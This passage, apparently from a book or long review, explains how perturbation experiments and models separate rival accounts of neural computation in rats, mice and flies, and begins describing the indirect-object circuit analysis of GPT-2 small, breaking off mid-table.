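Most of Erlich and colleagues' fits pooled trials from several rats, so they could miss differences in how individual rats reached their decisions. Pagan, Tang and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later looked for such differences in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2024). They trained rats on a harder task, which involved judging either the location or the pitch of a series of sounds and switching between the two rules. Silencing the FOF in three rats showed that it is necessary for the task. Recordings and choices from other rats suggest that animals can perform about equally well and still differ in how the relevant feature comes to influence their choices.

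### Two rules for the same sounds

Each trial starts with a one-second cue that indicates which rule applies. Short tones then play at random moments for 1.3 seconds, about 40 a second. Each tone is low or high and comes from the left or right speaker. Under the location rule, the rat gets water if it turns to the side that played more tones. Under the pitch rule, it has to turn right if most of the tones were high and left if most were low. The experimenters vary location and pitch independently, so the correct turn for the same sounds can depend on the rule. If 30 of 52 tones come from the left and 35 are high, the rat should go left under the location rule and right under the pitch rule.

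Most rats took two to five months to learn this. The rule stayed the same for at least 30 trials at a time, and after a change the rats adjusted within four trials.

When light silenced the FOF on both sides of the brain, the three rats no longer performed accurately, so the FOF is necessary for this task, as it is for counting clicks. The recordings came from seven other rats and covered 3,495 neurons over 199 sessions. Five of these rats had electrodes in the FOF, which yielded 3,285 of the neurons. The other two had electrodes in the medial prefrontal cortex, another frontal area, and Pagan and colleagues pooled the data because they saw no systematic difference between the areas. The evidence about necessity and the evidence about mechanism therefore come from different animals, and partly from different areas. Nobody silenced the FOF in a rat whose mechanism they had estimated, so we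 don't know whether rats with different mechanisms would respond differently.

Pagan and colleagues modelled the task on one that Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues described in 2013, in which monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of a cloud of dots. In both species, activity in frontal cortex reflected the irrelevant feature as well as the relevant one. The irrelevant evidence evidently reaches frontal cortex, although some other studies have found signs that the brain blocks it earlier. Something must then keep it from affecting the choice.

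### How a pulse moves the decision

We can treat the firing rates of 100 neurons at one moment as a point in a space with 100 dimensions. While the tones were playing, the part of the rats' neural activity that predicted their choice moved along a nearly straight line in this space. Pagan and colleagues call this line the choice axis and assume that it is a line attractor. In the earlier picture of a ball on a flat valley floor, a pulse of evidence can also push the ball up the side of the valley. The ball then rolls back down, but it may do so diagonally and come to rest further along the floor than where it started.

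Two dimensions are enough to work this out. Let *x* be the position along the choice axis and *y* the activity at right angles to it. Between pulses,

dx/dt = g·y/τ

dy/dt = −y/τ

The time constant τ determines how quickly *y* decays, and *g* determines how strongly *y* drives *x*. Suppose a pulse immediately changes the activity by the input vector **i** = (*i*₁, *i*₂). This changes *x* by *i*₁, and then by a further *g*·*i*₂ as *y* decays from *i*₂ to zero. The lasting change is *i*₁ + *g*·*i*₂, which is the dot product of **i** and the selection vector **s** = (1, *g*). The selection vector determines how much each component of **i** contributes to the lasting change.

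The same argument works for any number of neurons. Near a resting point, the activity **r** approximately follows d**r**/dt = M**r**, where the matrix M describes how the neurons influence one another. The eigenvectors of M are patterns of activity that grow or shrink independently. If these patterns are the columns of a matrix V, the amounts of each pattern in the activity are **e** = V⁻¹**r**, and each amount follows *e*ⱼ(*t*) = *e*ⱼ(0)·e^(λⱼ*t*). On a line attractor, one λ is zero, so its pattern persists. The others have negative real parts, so their patterns die away. The only lasting effect of a pulse **i** is therefore the amount of the persistent pattern it contains, which is **i** multiplied by the row of V⁻¹ that goes with the zero λ. That row is **s**, so the pulse moves the decision by **s**·**i**.

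### Three ways to make relevant evidence count more

To follow the rules, a rat needs the location of a tone to move its decision more when location is relevant than when it isn't:

**s**(relevant)·**i**(relevant) − **s**(irrelevant)·**i**(irrelevant) > 0

Write Δ**s** and Δ**i** for the changes in the two vectors from the irrelevant to the relevant condition, and **s̄** and **ī** for their averages over both conditions. The difference above is then exactly **s̄**·Δ**i** + Δ**s**·**ī**. (If we multiply this out, the terms that mix the two conditions cancel.) Pagan and colleagues also divide Δ**i** into a part along the choice axis, Δ**i**∥, and a part at right angles to it, Δ**i**⊥:

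difference = **s̄**·Δ**i**∥ + **s̄**·Δ**i**⊥ + Δ**s**·**ī**

A network that does the task must use at least one of these terms. In a direct input change, relevant pulses push the activity further along the choice axis. In an indirect input change, they push it further in some other direction, and the push carries over to the choice axis as the activity settles. In a selection change, the pulses have the same immediate effect under both rules, but the neurons interact differently afterwards.

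The next table gives an invented example of each, with (1, 0) as the choice axis.

| | **s**, irrelevant → relevant | **i**, irrelevant → relevant | **s**·**i**, irrelevant → relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input change | (1, 1), no change | (0, 0) → (1, 0) | 0 → 1 |
| Indirect input change | (1, 1), no change | (0, 0) → (0, 1) | 0 → 1 |
| Selection change | (1, 0) → (1, 1) | (0, 1), no change | 0 → 1 |

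With the selection change, a relevant pulse moves the decision by 1×0 + 1×1 = 1, and an irrelevant pulse moves it by 1×0 + 0×1 = 0. A real network can mix all three changes. If the terms were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, half of the effect would come from a direct input change.

The zeros for irrelevant input are a simplification, because the rats' frontal neurons did respond to irrelevant evidence. But an input change can occur even when the neurons respond. If an irrelevant pulse moves the activity by (1, −1) and **s** is (1, 1), recordings will show a clear response, but the pulse's lasting effect on the decision is 1 − 1 = 0. Input changes had looked unlikely because the monkeys' neurons responded to irrelevant evidence, and this example shows why that inference fails.

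### What complete silencing leaves open

Now suppose an experimenter silences the whole region while the tones play. Neither *x* nor *y* can change, and any area that reads the decision from this region receives no signal. All three networks fail completely under both rules, so the result provides no evidence about which network was running.

The two explanations also differ in where the computation happens. A selection change has to happen in the region that makes the decision, because it is a change in how that region's own neurons interact. An input change could happen elsewhere, such as in auditory cortex or on the pathway from there to the frontal areas. Silencing the FOF therefore doesn't show whether the FOF picks out the relevant feature or receives evidence that another area has already selected. There was a similar problem in distinguishing regions that sum evidence from regions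 that relay a total.

The response to a single pulse can reveal a direct input change. The table shows the distance along the choice axis between the responses to relevant and irrelevant pulses at different times, assuming τ is 100 milliseconds.

| Time after the pulse | Direct input change | Indirect input change | Selection change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 ms | 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
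| 300 ms | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A direct change produces the difference from the start, while the other two produce it gradually, as activity off the axis dies away. The last two columns are identical, so this measurement can't distinguish an indirect input change from a selection change. To tell them apart, the experimenters would need to know **s** under each rule, which they couldn't observe directly.

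### Do the rats really differ?

Because Pagan and colleagues knew when each tone had played, they could estimate the neurons' average response to one tone and follow it along the choice axis. They then took the response to a feature when it was relevant, subtracted the response when it was irrelevant, and fitted a straight line to the difference over time. A flat line suggests a direct input change, and a rising line suggests one or both of the gradual mechanisms.

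The slopes varied widely from rat to rat. They also varied within rats, since a rat's slope for location did not predict its slope for pitch. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks*, a paper on networks trained to make multisensory decisions, points out that most studies treat differences between individuals as noise and average them out. The average of one direct and one gradual rat in the table would start at 0.5 and rise toward 1, which is wrong for both rats.

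Noisy estimates would also produce varied slopes, so the variation alone proves little. The rats' behaviour provides a stronger test. If a rat uses a direct input change, a relevant tone should have its full advantage over an irrelevant one even when it plays just before the decision, whereas if the mechanism is gradual, a late tone doesn't have time to gain that advantage. In the example, the difference would be 0.95 for a tone played 300 milliseconds before the decision but only 0.18 for one played 20 milliseconds before. So the more steeply the neural difference rises after a tone, the more steeply the behavioural difference should fall toward the end of the sounds.

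Across 18 rats, the behavioural curves varied about as much as the neural ones. For the seven rats with recordings, Pagan and colleagues compared the slopes of the two curves, using tones from the first half of the trial for the neural slope and from the second half for the behavioural slope. The correlation was −0.73, in the predicted direction. Random errors in two separate measurements should not correlate this strongly, so at least some of the variation is probably real.

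The sample is small, though. Seven rats and two features give 14 points, and the two points from each rat may not be fully independent. For each feature alone, the correlation was −0.71, which is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with seven points. The neural estimates must also differ in quality, because they came from 2,047 neurons in one rat and only 54 in another.

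The evidence is also stronger that the rats differ in how quickly the rule affects their decisions than that they differ in mechanism. Two rats could rely on a selection change, with off-axis activity that dies away in 30 milliseconds in one and 300 in the other. The faster rat would have flatter neural and behavioural curves, just as if it relied more on a direct input change. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that they could mistake very fast dynamics for an input change. They think this is unlikely in most of their rats because the slopes varied smoothly between animals, but smoothly varying time constants would produce that pattern too.

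It is also unclear whether the FOF itself runs the process. *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields* describes the FOF in the click-counting task as a readout of the provisional choice. If the same is true here, the responses along the choice axis may partly reflect a computation in the striatum or elsewhere. These responses could still differ between rats for the reasons Pagan and colleagues give, but the vectors **s** and **i** would then describe a larger network that includes the FOF.

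### Networks that learned only some of the solutions

Mante and colleagues had also trained artificial networks on the monkeys' task and examined how the networks solved it. They found selection changes, which became the leading explanation of how brains solve the task too. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023) explain in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs)* why this analysis could only have found selection changes.

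Each unit in such a network adds up its inputs and passes the total through a curve that flattens at both ends. Suppose the signal for one rule puts a unit on the steep part of its curve, where increasing the input by 1 raises the output by 0.9, and the signal for the other rule puts it near the top, where the same increase raises the output by 0.1. A pulse that adds 1 to the input has the same immediate effect under both rules if we describe the network by the units' total inputs, but if we describe it by their outputs, the effect is 0.9 under one rule and 0.1 under the other. The 2013 analysis used total inputs, so it attributed every difference between the rules to the interactions among units.

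Both descriptions predict the same activity, so whether a network uses an input change or a selection change depends partly on which variable we use to describe it. For recordings, the neurons' output is a fairly natural choice, since that is what electrodes like those in the rats detect. But two researchers could still agree on every event in a network and classify its mechanism differently.

Pagan, Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis with outputs on 1,000 newly trained networks of 100 units each. Most still relied mainly on selection changes. The team then used the three-term equation to adjust the input connections of trained networks so that they produced any chosen mixture of the terms. These engineered networks all did the task, and their average activity looked much like the rats'. Anyone who had compared only trained networks with the data would have found a good match and might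 have concluded that the rats also relied mainly on selection changes.

Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, suggest one reason training favours selection changes. In a very simple network, evidence has only one route to the decision, and a rule can only change how it enters. If evidence can also pass through intermediate patterns of activity, a rule can open or close those later steps too. A network with rich connections has many later steps but few points of entry, so training has more ways to produce a selection change. Across 3,892 trained networks, those with more complex connections relied more on selection changes (rank correlation 0.92).

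Zhang and colleagues also found a sign of selection changes in the neural activity itself, where responses to a pulse rise and then fall before the decision. This sign was reliable in trained networks, but they could make it fail by adding activity that played no part in the task, and real brains probably have plenty of such activity. They also built two networks with different mechanisms but the same neural activity, so no analysis of recordings could tell them apart, however many neurons it included.

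The original monkey recordings are also ambiguous. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models directly to the neurons' average responses. Models in which only the interactions among neurons could change with the rule fitted about as well as models in which only the inputs could change. Letting both change did not improve the fit, and letting neither change made it substantially worse. So the data show that the inputs or the interactions change with the rule, but not which.

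### How safe are the assumptions?

The formula **s**·**i** assumes that the neurons interact linearly. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues' results give this assumption some support, because a more flexible model that could capture nonlinear dynamics described the monkeys' activity hardly better than the linear ones did under either rule. However, *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) reports that in trained networks a linear approximation was off by only about 10% at each step, yet over many steps its predictions drifted away from what the network did. The formula could have the same problem because it predicts where the activity finally settles after a pulse.

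The three-term equation also assumes that the choice axis points the same way under both rules. This held up well in the rats. The average angle between the two axes was 1.6 degrees, and in six of the seven animals it was not reliably different from zero. In monkey parietal cortex, however, another group found that the choice axis rotated between two tasks. Pagan and colleagues show that the equation needs a fourth term when the axis rotates, but the approach stays the same.

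The line attractor is the most doubtful assumption. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), working in the same laboratory, recorded from frontal cortex and striatum in 12 rats that were counting clicks. They fitted one model that could learn almost any two-dimensional dynamics and another that allowed only the standard proposals, including line attractors. The flexible model described the neurons' activity better. Early in the trial, the clicks moved the activity along a roughly straight path, but activity pushed off that path did not return to it. Later, the region's internal dynamics took over and carried the activity in a different direction. Clicks played after this switch had almost no effect on the rat's choice, so Luo and colleagues interpret the switch as the moment when the rat makes up its mind.

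If the same happens when rats switch between rules, the valley has a broad floor, and some of the off-axis activity in the example would not die away. The gradual mechanisms could still work if other activity died away. A rat that commits early would also give late tones less weight whatever mechanism it used, so commitment could explain part of the fall in the behavioural curves. It doesn't obviously explain why that fall should match the neural response to tones from the first half of the trial. Luo and colleagues' rats had only one rule, and nobody has yet reported the same analysis for rats that switch.

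### Pushing the activity instead of silencing it

Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers will probably need to disturb the activity and map the connections, as well as record and build models. Based on the equations, one useful disturbance would be to bypass the sounds and briefly push the region's activity by (0, 1) under each rule. In the two networks with input changes, **s** is (1, 1) throughout, so the push would move the decision by 1 under both rules. In the network with a selection change, it would move the decision by 1 when **s** is (1, 1) and have no lasting effect when **s** is (1, 0). This would distinguish the indirect input change from the selection change, which the pulse responses could not do.

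The experiment would be difficult. The experimenter would have to excite a particular pattern of neurons, since exciting the whole region could move the activity in several directions whose effects cancel out. The same light might also change the neurons' firing by different amounts under the two rules, as the same input did in the artificial unit. The experimenter would therefore have to record the neurons during stimulation and check that their immediate response was the same under both rules.

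## Perturbations chosen to separate rival models in mice and flies

A targeted perturbation of the rats' frontal cortex would be worth the effort because the rival models predict different results. Experimenters have done simpler tests of this kind in mice and flies, where they first write down the candidate models, then look for a perturbation that would make the models' predictions differ, and then intervene. Erlich and colleagues largely worked in the other order, silencing the rats' FOF and then fitting models to the choices. In that order, it is partly luck whether the silencing separates the models that matter.

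### A memory that returns to its place

An input to a neuron usually affects its output for only about 20 milliseconds, yet neurons that represent a plan can stay active for several seconds (Simons Foundation, *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory*, 2019). *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) reviews models in which units whose own activity fades quickly keep one another active, so the network holds a memory for longer than any unit could alone. Hidehiko Inagaki, Karel Svoboda and colleagues (2019) tested which kind of network holds a short-term memory in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), a frontal area that mice need to plan licks.

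In their task, a cue indicated which way to lick, and the mouse had to wait before responding. During the wait, many ALM neurons stayed active in a way that predicted the lick's direction. Three kinds of network could produce this activity: an integrator, which keeps a running total of its input; a continuous attractor, like the flat valley floor; or a network with a few discrete attractors, like the landscape with one pit for "left" and one for "right".

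In an invented example, activity of +1 represents a memory of "right" and −1 a memory of "left", and the mouse licks right if the activity is above zero at the end. An experimenter briefly pushes the activity from +1 toward −1.

| Push | Integrator or continuous attractor | Two discrete attractors |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1, licks right | +1, licks right |
| −0.6 | Stays at +0.4, licks right | Returns to +1, licks right |
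| −1.4 | Stays at −0.4, licks left | Continues to −1, licks left |

The first two models share a column because neither pulls the activity back along the line. (An integrator still receiving input would keep climbing after the push, but from the wrong level.) The licks are the same in both columns but the activity ends up in different places, so an experimenter who measured only behaviour could not tell which network the mouse has.

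Inagaki and colleagues recorded from ALM and used light to shift its activity briefly during the wait. Undisturbed activity moved toward one of two end points, one for each lick direction. After a disturbance, it usually returned to the same end point, but occasionally it went to the other, and the mouse then licked the wrong way. These results contradict both the integrator and the continuous attractor models, which predict that a push along the line will leave a lasting displacement.

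Piet and colleagues had inferred a similar memory with two stable states in the rat FOF by fitting models to choices. The mouse experiment is more direct because the experimenters saw the activity return.

A fourth possibility is that another area holds the memory and ALM only follows it. ALM's activity would then return after a disturbance whatever kind of network the other area was. But a follower should not settle at the wrong end point while the memory it follows is still correct, so the occasional switches suggest that ALM helps to hold the memory. ALM could still share the memory with areas it exchanges signals with, since a strong enough disturbance in ALM might flip the whole loop. The experiment therefore provides better evidence about the form of the memory than about its location.

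### Pausing a timer or rewinding it

Inagaki's laboratory later used the same strategy to separate the roles of two areas. In *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* (Yang, Inagaki and colleagues, 2025), mice had to wait one to three seconds after a cue before licking for a reward. Nothing signalled the length of the wait, and licking too early ended the trial, so the mice adjusted their timing based on recent trials.

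Earlier experiments had shown that both ALM and the striatum are necessary for timing. Their activity also looks similar, with many neurons in both areas firing faster and faster until the lick, and the ramp is steeper when the mouse licks early. The activity of about 68% of ALM neurons and 56% of striatal neurons stretched or compressed to fit the length of the wait. So neither necessity tests nor recordings could show which area, if either, was keeping time.

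Yang and colleagues listed what should happen after an area is briefly silenced, for each of several roles the area might have. Suppose a ramp rises by 10 units a second and triggers a lick at 20, so the mouse normally licks after 2 seconds. An experimenter silences an area from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds.

| Role of the silenced area | Ramp just after silencing | Time of lick |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a ramp generated elsewhere | 15 | 2.0 s |
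| Supplies the input that an integrator elsewhere adds up | 10 | 2.5 s |
| Integrates, and silencing erases the total | 0 | 3.5 s |
| Integrates, and silencing subtracts 6 units a second | 7 | 2.8 s |

When the experimenters silenced ALM for 0.6 seconds, including 0.3 seconds in which they gradually dimmed the light, the mice licked 0.47 seconds later than usual. Activity in both areas quickly returned to the level it had reached before the silencing and resumed climbing from there. This matches the second row. Because ALM was almost completely silent, some other part of the brain must have kept the total while ALM was silenced.

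Inhibiting the striatum, by contrast, made the ramp fall gradually in both areas. The ramp then resumed from the lower level, delaying the lick by more than the length of the inhibition, as in the last row. Yang and colleagues conclude that silencing ALM pauses the timer and inhibiting the striatum rewinds it. They think the striatum belongs to a network that integrates input from ALM, which fits earlier evidence that the striatum helps rats add up clicks.

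The result also limits what we can conclude from the memory task. Here ALM resumed its ramp from an arbitrary level, which a network with only two stable states could not do. Either ALM works differently in the two tasks, or it depends on other areas to restore its activity in at least one of them.

A test of this kind can rule out only the models on the list, and it's easy to think of another that would also rewind. Suppose an integrator outside the striatum receives +16 units a second from the striatum and −6 from elsewhere. Normally it climbs by 10 a second. With the striatum silent it falls by 6 a second, as in the last row, although the striatum only supplies an input. Yang and colleagues partly guard against this by describing the striatum as part of an integrating network and their data as consistent with that model. Each row of their list also describes a role rather than a particular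 equation, so it covers many possible networks. Distinguishing this model from theirs would still take another experiment.

### Stimulating five neurons at a time

A perturbation can be much more selective than silencing an area. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024), Vinograd, Nair and colleagues stimulated chosen neurons in a part of the mouse hypothalamus involved in aggression. The researchers included David Anderson, who had defended the phrase "necessary and sufficient".

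*An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* proposed from recordings that activity in this region moves along a line as a fight escalates. But a region can show such activity without generating it, if it receives a slowly changing signal from elsewhere. Vinograd and colleagues therefore wanted to change the activity directly, in mice whose heads were held still. These mice could not fight, so they watched other mice fight, which produced similar activity in many of the same neurons.

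For each mouse, the team fitted a model with one slow and one fast dimension of activity, then picked the neurons that contributed most to each dimension. After removing the other mice, they used light to excite five of the chosen neurons at a time, in two-second pulses with 20-second gaps.

The fitted model predicts quite different effects for the two groups. If activity along the slow dimension decays with a time constant of 100 seconds, about 82% of a pulse's effect remains after 20 seconds. If each pulse adds 1 and the gaps last 20 seconds, the activity left after each of the first three gaps is 0.82, 1.49 and 2.04. With a time constant of 5 seconds, an invented value for the fast dimension, only about 2% of each pulse remains after a gap, so almost nothing builds up. A region that only received its slow activity from other regions should not accumulate pulses along either dimension.

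In eight mice, stimulating the slow neurons moved the activity up the line in steps, although it levelled off after the third pulse. In seven mice, stimulating the fast neurons produced brief responses that faded in each gap between pulses. Vinograd and colleagues also excited the fast neurons after moving the activity up the line. The activity left the line briefly, then returned to its new position rather than its original one. A line of resting points predicts this result, which is hard to explain with a single resting point and quick decay.

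But the line is only approximate, since activity slid slowly back down it between pulses. Over several minutes, the network would behave like one with a single resting point. The build-up also appeared in slow neurons that the light had not targeted, even when the team excluded all neurons within 50 micrometres of a target. This suggests that the neurons excite one another, although the signals could in principle pass through another region.

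The team then used simulations to compare two ways the neurons might sustain their activity. At the connection density the team had estimated, networks with fast excitatory connections could not hold activity for long enough, but networks with signals lasting around 20 seconds could if strong inhibition kept them stable. Chemical messengers such as neuropeptides could supply signals that slow. The evidence for slow transmission comes from the fit of the simulations, since the stimulation experiment was not designed to separate fast from slow transmission.

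The stimulation is good evidence about how the network stores a quantity, but weak evidence that this quantity is the "affective state" in the paper's title. Exciting the neurons caused no obvious change in the behaviour of the restrained mice. The link to aggression comes mainly from recordings, in which activity along the line tracks how intense an encounter is.

### Predicting deficits from a wiring diagram

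The models described so far have had one or two variables. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, instead simulated 127,400 neurons of the fruit fly's brain, using a wiring diagram with about 50 million connections. They did not train the model on any task.

Each simulated neuron has a voltage *v* that rests at −52 millivolts, and it fires when *v* reaches −45. Its input *g* jumps whenever a neuron connected to it fires, and the two then change according to

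dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest))/T

dg/dt = −g/τ

where *T* is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5. The size of the jump is the number of synapses between the two neurons times 0.275 millivolts, with a minus sign if the upstream neuron is inhibitory. By these equations, a single upstream spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 synapses. If the upstream neuron fires 100 times a second, its effects add up and about 50 synapses are enough.

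Shiu and colleagues took every value except the 0.275 from earlier measurements or models. They chose 0.275 so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthpart, to about 80% of its maximum.

To predict the effect of silencing a neuron, they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, deleted the chosen neuron's output, and checked how much MN9 fired. If MN9's firing fell by at least 20% at any of eight strengths of sugar input, they classed the neuron as required. To predict the effect of activation, they excited the neuron alone and checked whether MN9 fired at all. In the model, 47 neurons responded to sugar and could drive MN9, and 14 of these were also required. Silencing generally mattered most when the sugar signal was weak, so a neuron can be necessary for tasting weak sugar water but not strong. This is presumably because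 a strong signal has more routes to MN9.

The researchers could check 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91% were correct. That figure includes a test in which they activated 106 types of neuron in real flies. The model was right about 101 of them, or 95%, but only 14 types made the fly extend its mouthpart, so predicting "no effect" for every type would have been right 87% of the time. On the remaining predictions, the model's accuracy was 84%.

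The silencing predictions for water are more informative, because the two outcomes were about equally common. The team silenced six types of neuron that are required in the model for extending the mouthpart to water, and five of them mattered in flies. They also silenced five types that respond to water in the model but are not required there, and four of these did not matter in flies either.

Some tests also distinguished the model from a simpler account based only on the number of direct synapses. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that helps to trigger grooming, through 103 and 78 synapses, so the simpler account predicts that both groups excite it. In the model, only the first group did so strongly, and recordings from flies matched this result. A possible reason, based on the model, is that the second group also excites three neurons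 that probably inhibit aBN1. When those three were silenced in the simulation, the second group could activate aBN1. Nobody had yet tried this in a fly, but the two accounts predict different results.

The team also tested a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which other researchers had thought made food attractive. The model predicted that Ir94e neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not completely suppress it on strong sugar, whereas bitter-sensing neurons would suppress feeding on both. Flies behaved as predicted.

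### What the fly model leaves out

The model's simplifications plausibly explain several of the failures. Every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting an inactive neuron does nothing. In real flies, activating a neuron called Phantom makes the mouthpart extend, probably because Phantom inhibits a second neuron that normally inhibits a third, which drives feeding. The model cannot reproduce this effect because its second neuron is already silent.

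The model also leaves out neuropeptides, the fly's internal state, the shapes of neurons, and direct electrical connections between cells. It did not predict that a neuron called Usnea is important for sugar feeding. When the researchers reduced the expression of a neuropeptide-processing gene in Usnea alone, the flies had the same deficit as flies with Usnea silenced, which suggests that Usnea communicates partly through signals absent from the model.

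Shiu and colleagues reply that a simple model at least makes its assumptions explicit, and that they trust broad differences between conditions more than exact firing rates. When they raised or lowered the model's one free parameter by 30%, its accuracy stayed between 85% and 88%. The model is more sensitive to the assumption that the transmitter glutamate is always inhibitory. When they treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

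Even a perfect score would not be a description of the computation. The chip lesions did not reveal the adder, and the fly model can similarly predict that silencing a neuron will stop a fly from feeding without anyone stating the rule the brain uses to weigh sugar against bitterness. The model does make such a rule easier to look for, because a researcher can simulate thousands of interventions and follow the activity from neuron to neuron.

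### Good fits from the wrong model

*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tests how misleading a close fit to unperturbed activity can be. The researchers simulated two circuits in which area A sent signals to area B. In the second circuit, B also sent signals back to A. They adjusted the circuits until their unperturbed activity was nearly identical, then trained other networks to reproduce that activity without using the wiring or any perturbed trials.

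A generic network matched the undisturbed activity best, but when the researchers silenced or excited area B, its predictions of how often the circuit would respond were off by 48.5 percentage points on average. A network with more biological constraints matched the undisturbed activity slightly less well, but its predictions were off by only 7 points. The most useful constraints were that each neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets and that inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area. The constrained network also better predicted how silencing parts of cortex would affect licking in real mice, though it was still off by 16 points on average and underestimated the importance of three of the six areas.

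Modellers can reasonably answer the complaint that a wrong model can fit the data by holding back the perturbed trials and testing the model on them. This test is considerably harder to pass than fitting unperturbed activity, but passing it doesn't guarantee that the model is right. Two networks could agree on every silencing anyone has tried and differ on the next, and silencing a whole area is a coarse test of how its neurons interact.

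### Disturbances outside the normal range

A disturbance might also create activity that never occurs naturally, so the response would show how the network behaves under abnormal conditions. The ball in the valley could roll back after a small push but behave quite differently if thrown over the ridge. Sudden silencing can also disrupt circuits elsewhere, as silencing Nif did in songbirds.

Vinograd and colleagues addressed this by checking that the stimulated neurons were about as active as they were when the mouse watched a fight. That makes the result more convincing, although exciting five neurons together may still produce a pattern that is rare in normal activity.

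Yang and colleagues could not make the same argument about ALM, because they silenced it almost completely. They worried mainly that the burst of activity after silencing could trigger a lick, so they kept the silencing short, dimmed the light gradually, and used only the first two days of ALM silencing because the burst grew over sessions. As a gentler test, they made the cue fainter or louder on some trials. The integrator model predicts that this will change the slope of the ramp. Fainter cues produced shallower ramps and later licks, and louder cues did the reverse. A quiet sound is well within a mouse's normal experience, so the result supports the integrator model without relying on silencing, though it does not show which area integrates.

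The right model may also depend on the stimulus. According to one theory, connections in visual cortex amplify weak signals but make neurons compete when signals are strong. Kong (2026), in *Single-cell perturbations reveal adaptive, stimulus-dependent recurrence in visual cortex*, reports that networks in ferrets switch between amplification and competition. An experimenter who disturbed single cells under only one kind of stimulus could therefore reject a model that is wrong for that stimulus but right for others.

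## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

A language model is easier to experiment on than a mouse or a fly. Researchers can record every part of it, rerun a sentence with identical results, and change one internal signal while holding the others fixed. But as Jonas and Kording found with the microprocessor, removing parts and noting what fails may not reveal the steps of the computation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to overcome this problem. It studies how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

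### How a transformer carries information forward

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then revise these lists in turn. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a small network called an MLP, which works on one position at a time. Every component reads the current list and adds its own output to it, so at the end

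final list = starting list + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLPs

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value at each position. It compares the query with the keys at that position and every earlier one, and turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. Its output at that position is the weighted sum of the corresponding values, after a fixed transformation. If a head at the final "to" puts a weight of 0.6 on "Mary" and 0.1 on the first "John", its output there mostly reflects the value from "Mary", and researchers say that the head attends to "Mary".

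After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. If the logit of "Mary" is higher than the logit of "John" by *d*, "Mary" is e^*d* times as probable. Wang and colleagues used this logit difference as their main measure. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other. GPT-2 gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Because the final list is a sum, researchers can also estimate how much each head directly adds to the difference, although the model also applies a final rescaling that depends on the whole list.

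### Twenty-six heads and three steps

The sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Each sentence contains one name once and another twice, and the correct completion is the name that appears once. Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 finds all the names (Mary, John, John), removes the repeated one (John), and outputs the one that remains. They attributed this computation to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

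| Group | Heads | Main attention in the example | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | From "went" to the first "John" | Record which word came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | From the second "John" to "went" | Produce the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
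| Name movers | 3 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | From the final "to" to various names | Copy names when the name movers are ablated |

### Ablating, patching and reading the heads

The claim that these heads are enough for the task rests on ablation. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences built from the same templates but with three different names. This mean ablation keeps what those sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes information about which name it is. Zeros would have been simpler, but later components may depend on a head's usual level of output. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language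 models?*, point out that a failure after zero ablation could mean either that the ablated part was important or that the model was in a state it never normally enters.

The ablations left all the MLPs working. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of these later MLPs destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The 26 heads are therefore enough only when combined with MLPs whose role nobody had explained.

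The evidence for the connections between heads comes from patching, which replaces activity on one sentence with activity from another. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, a version that changes only what one head sends to a chosen destination and holds the other heads at their normal output. They first found that changing what heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sent directly to the output lowered the logit difference most, and identified these heads as the name movers. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.) They then looked for heads that affected the name movers' queries, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued backwards from there.

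Activation patching, which replaces a head's whole output, helped show what the S-inhibition heads transmit. Their output could carry the repeated name itself or the position where that name first appeared. Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' output from altered sentences that kept one kind of information the same and randomized or reversed the other. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

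| Information about the name | Position unchanged | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
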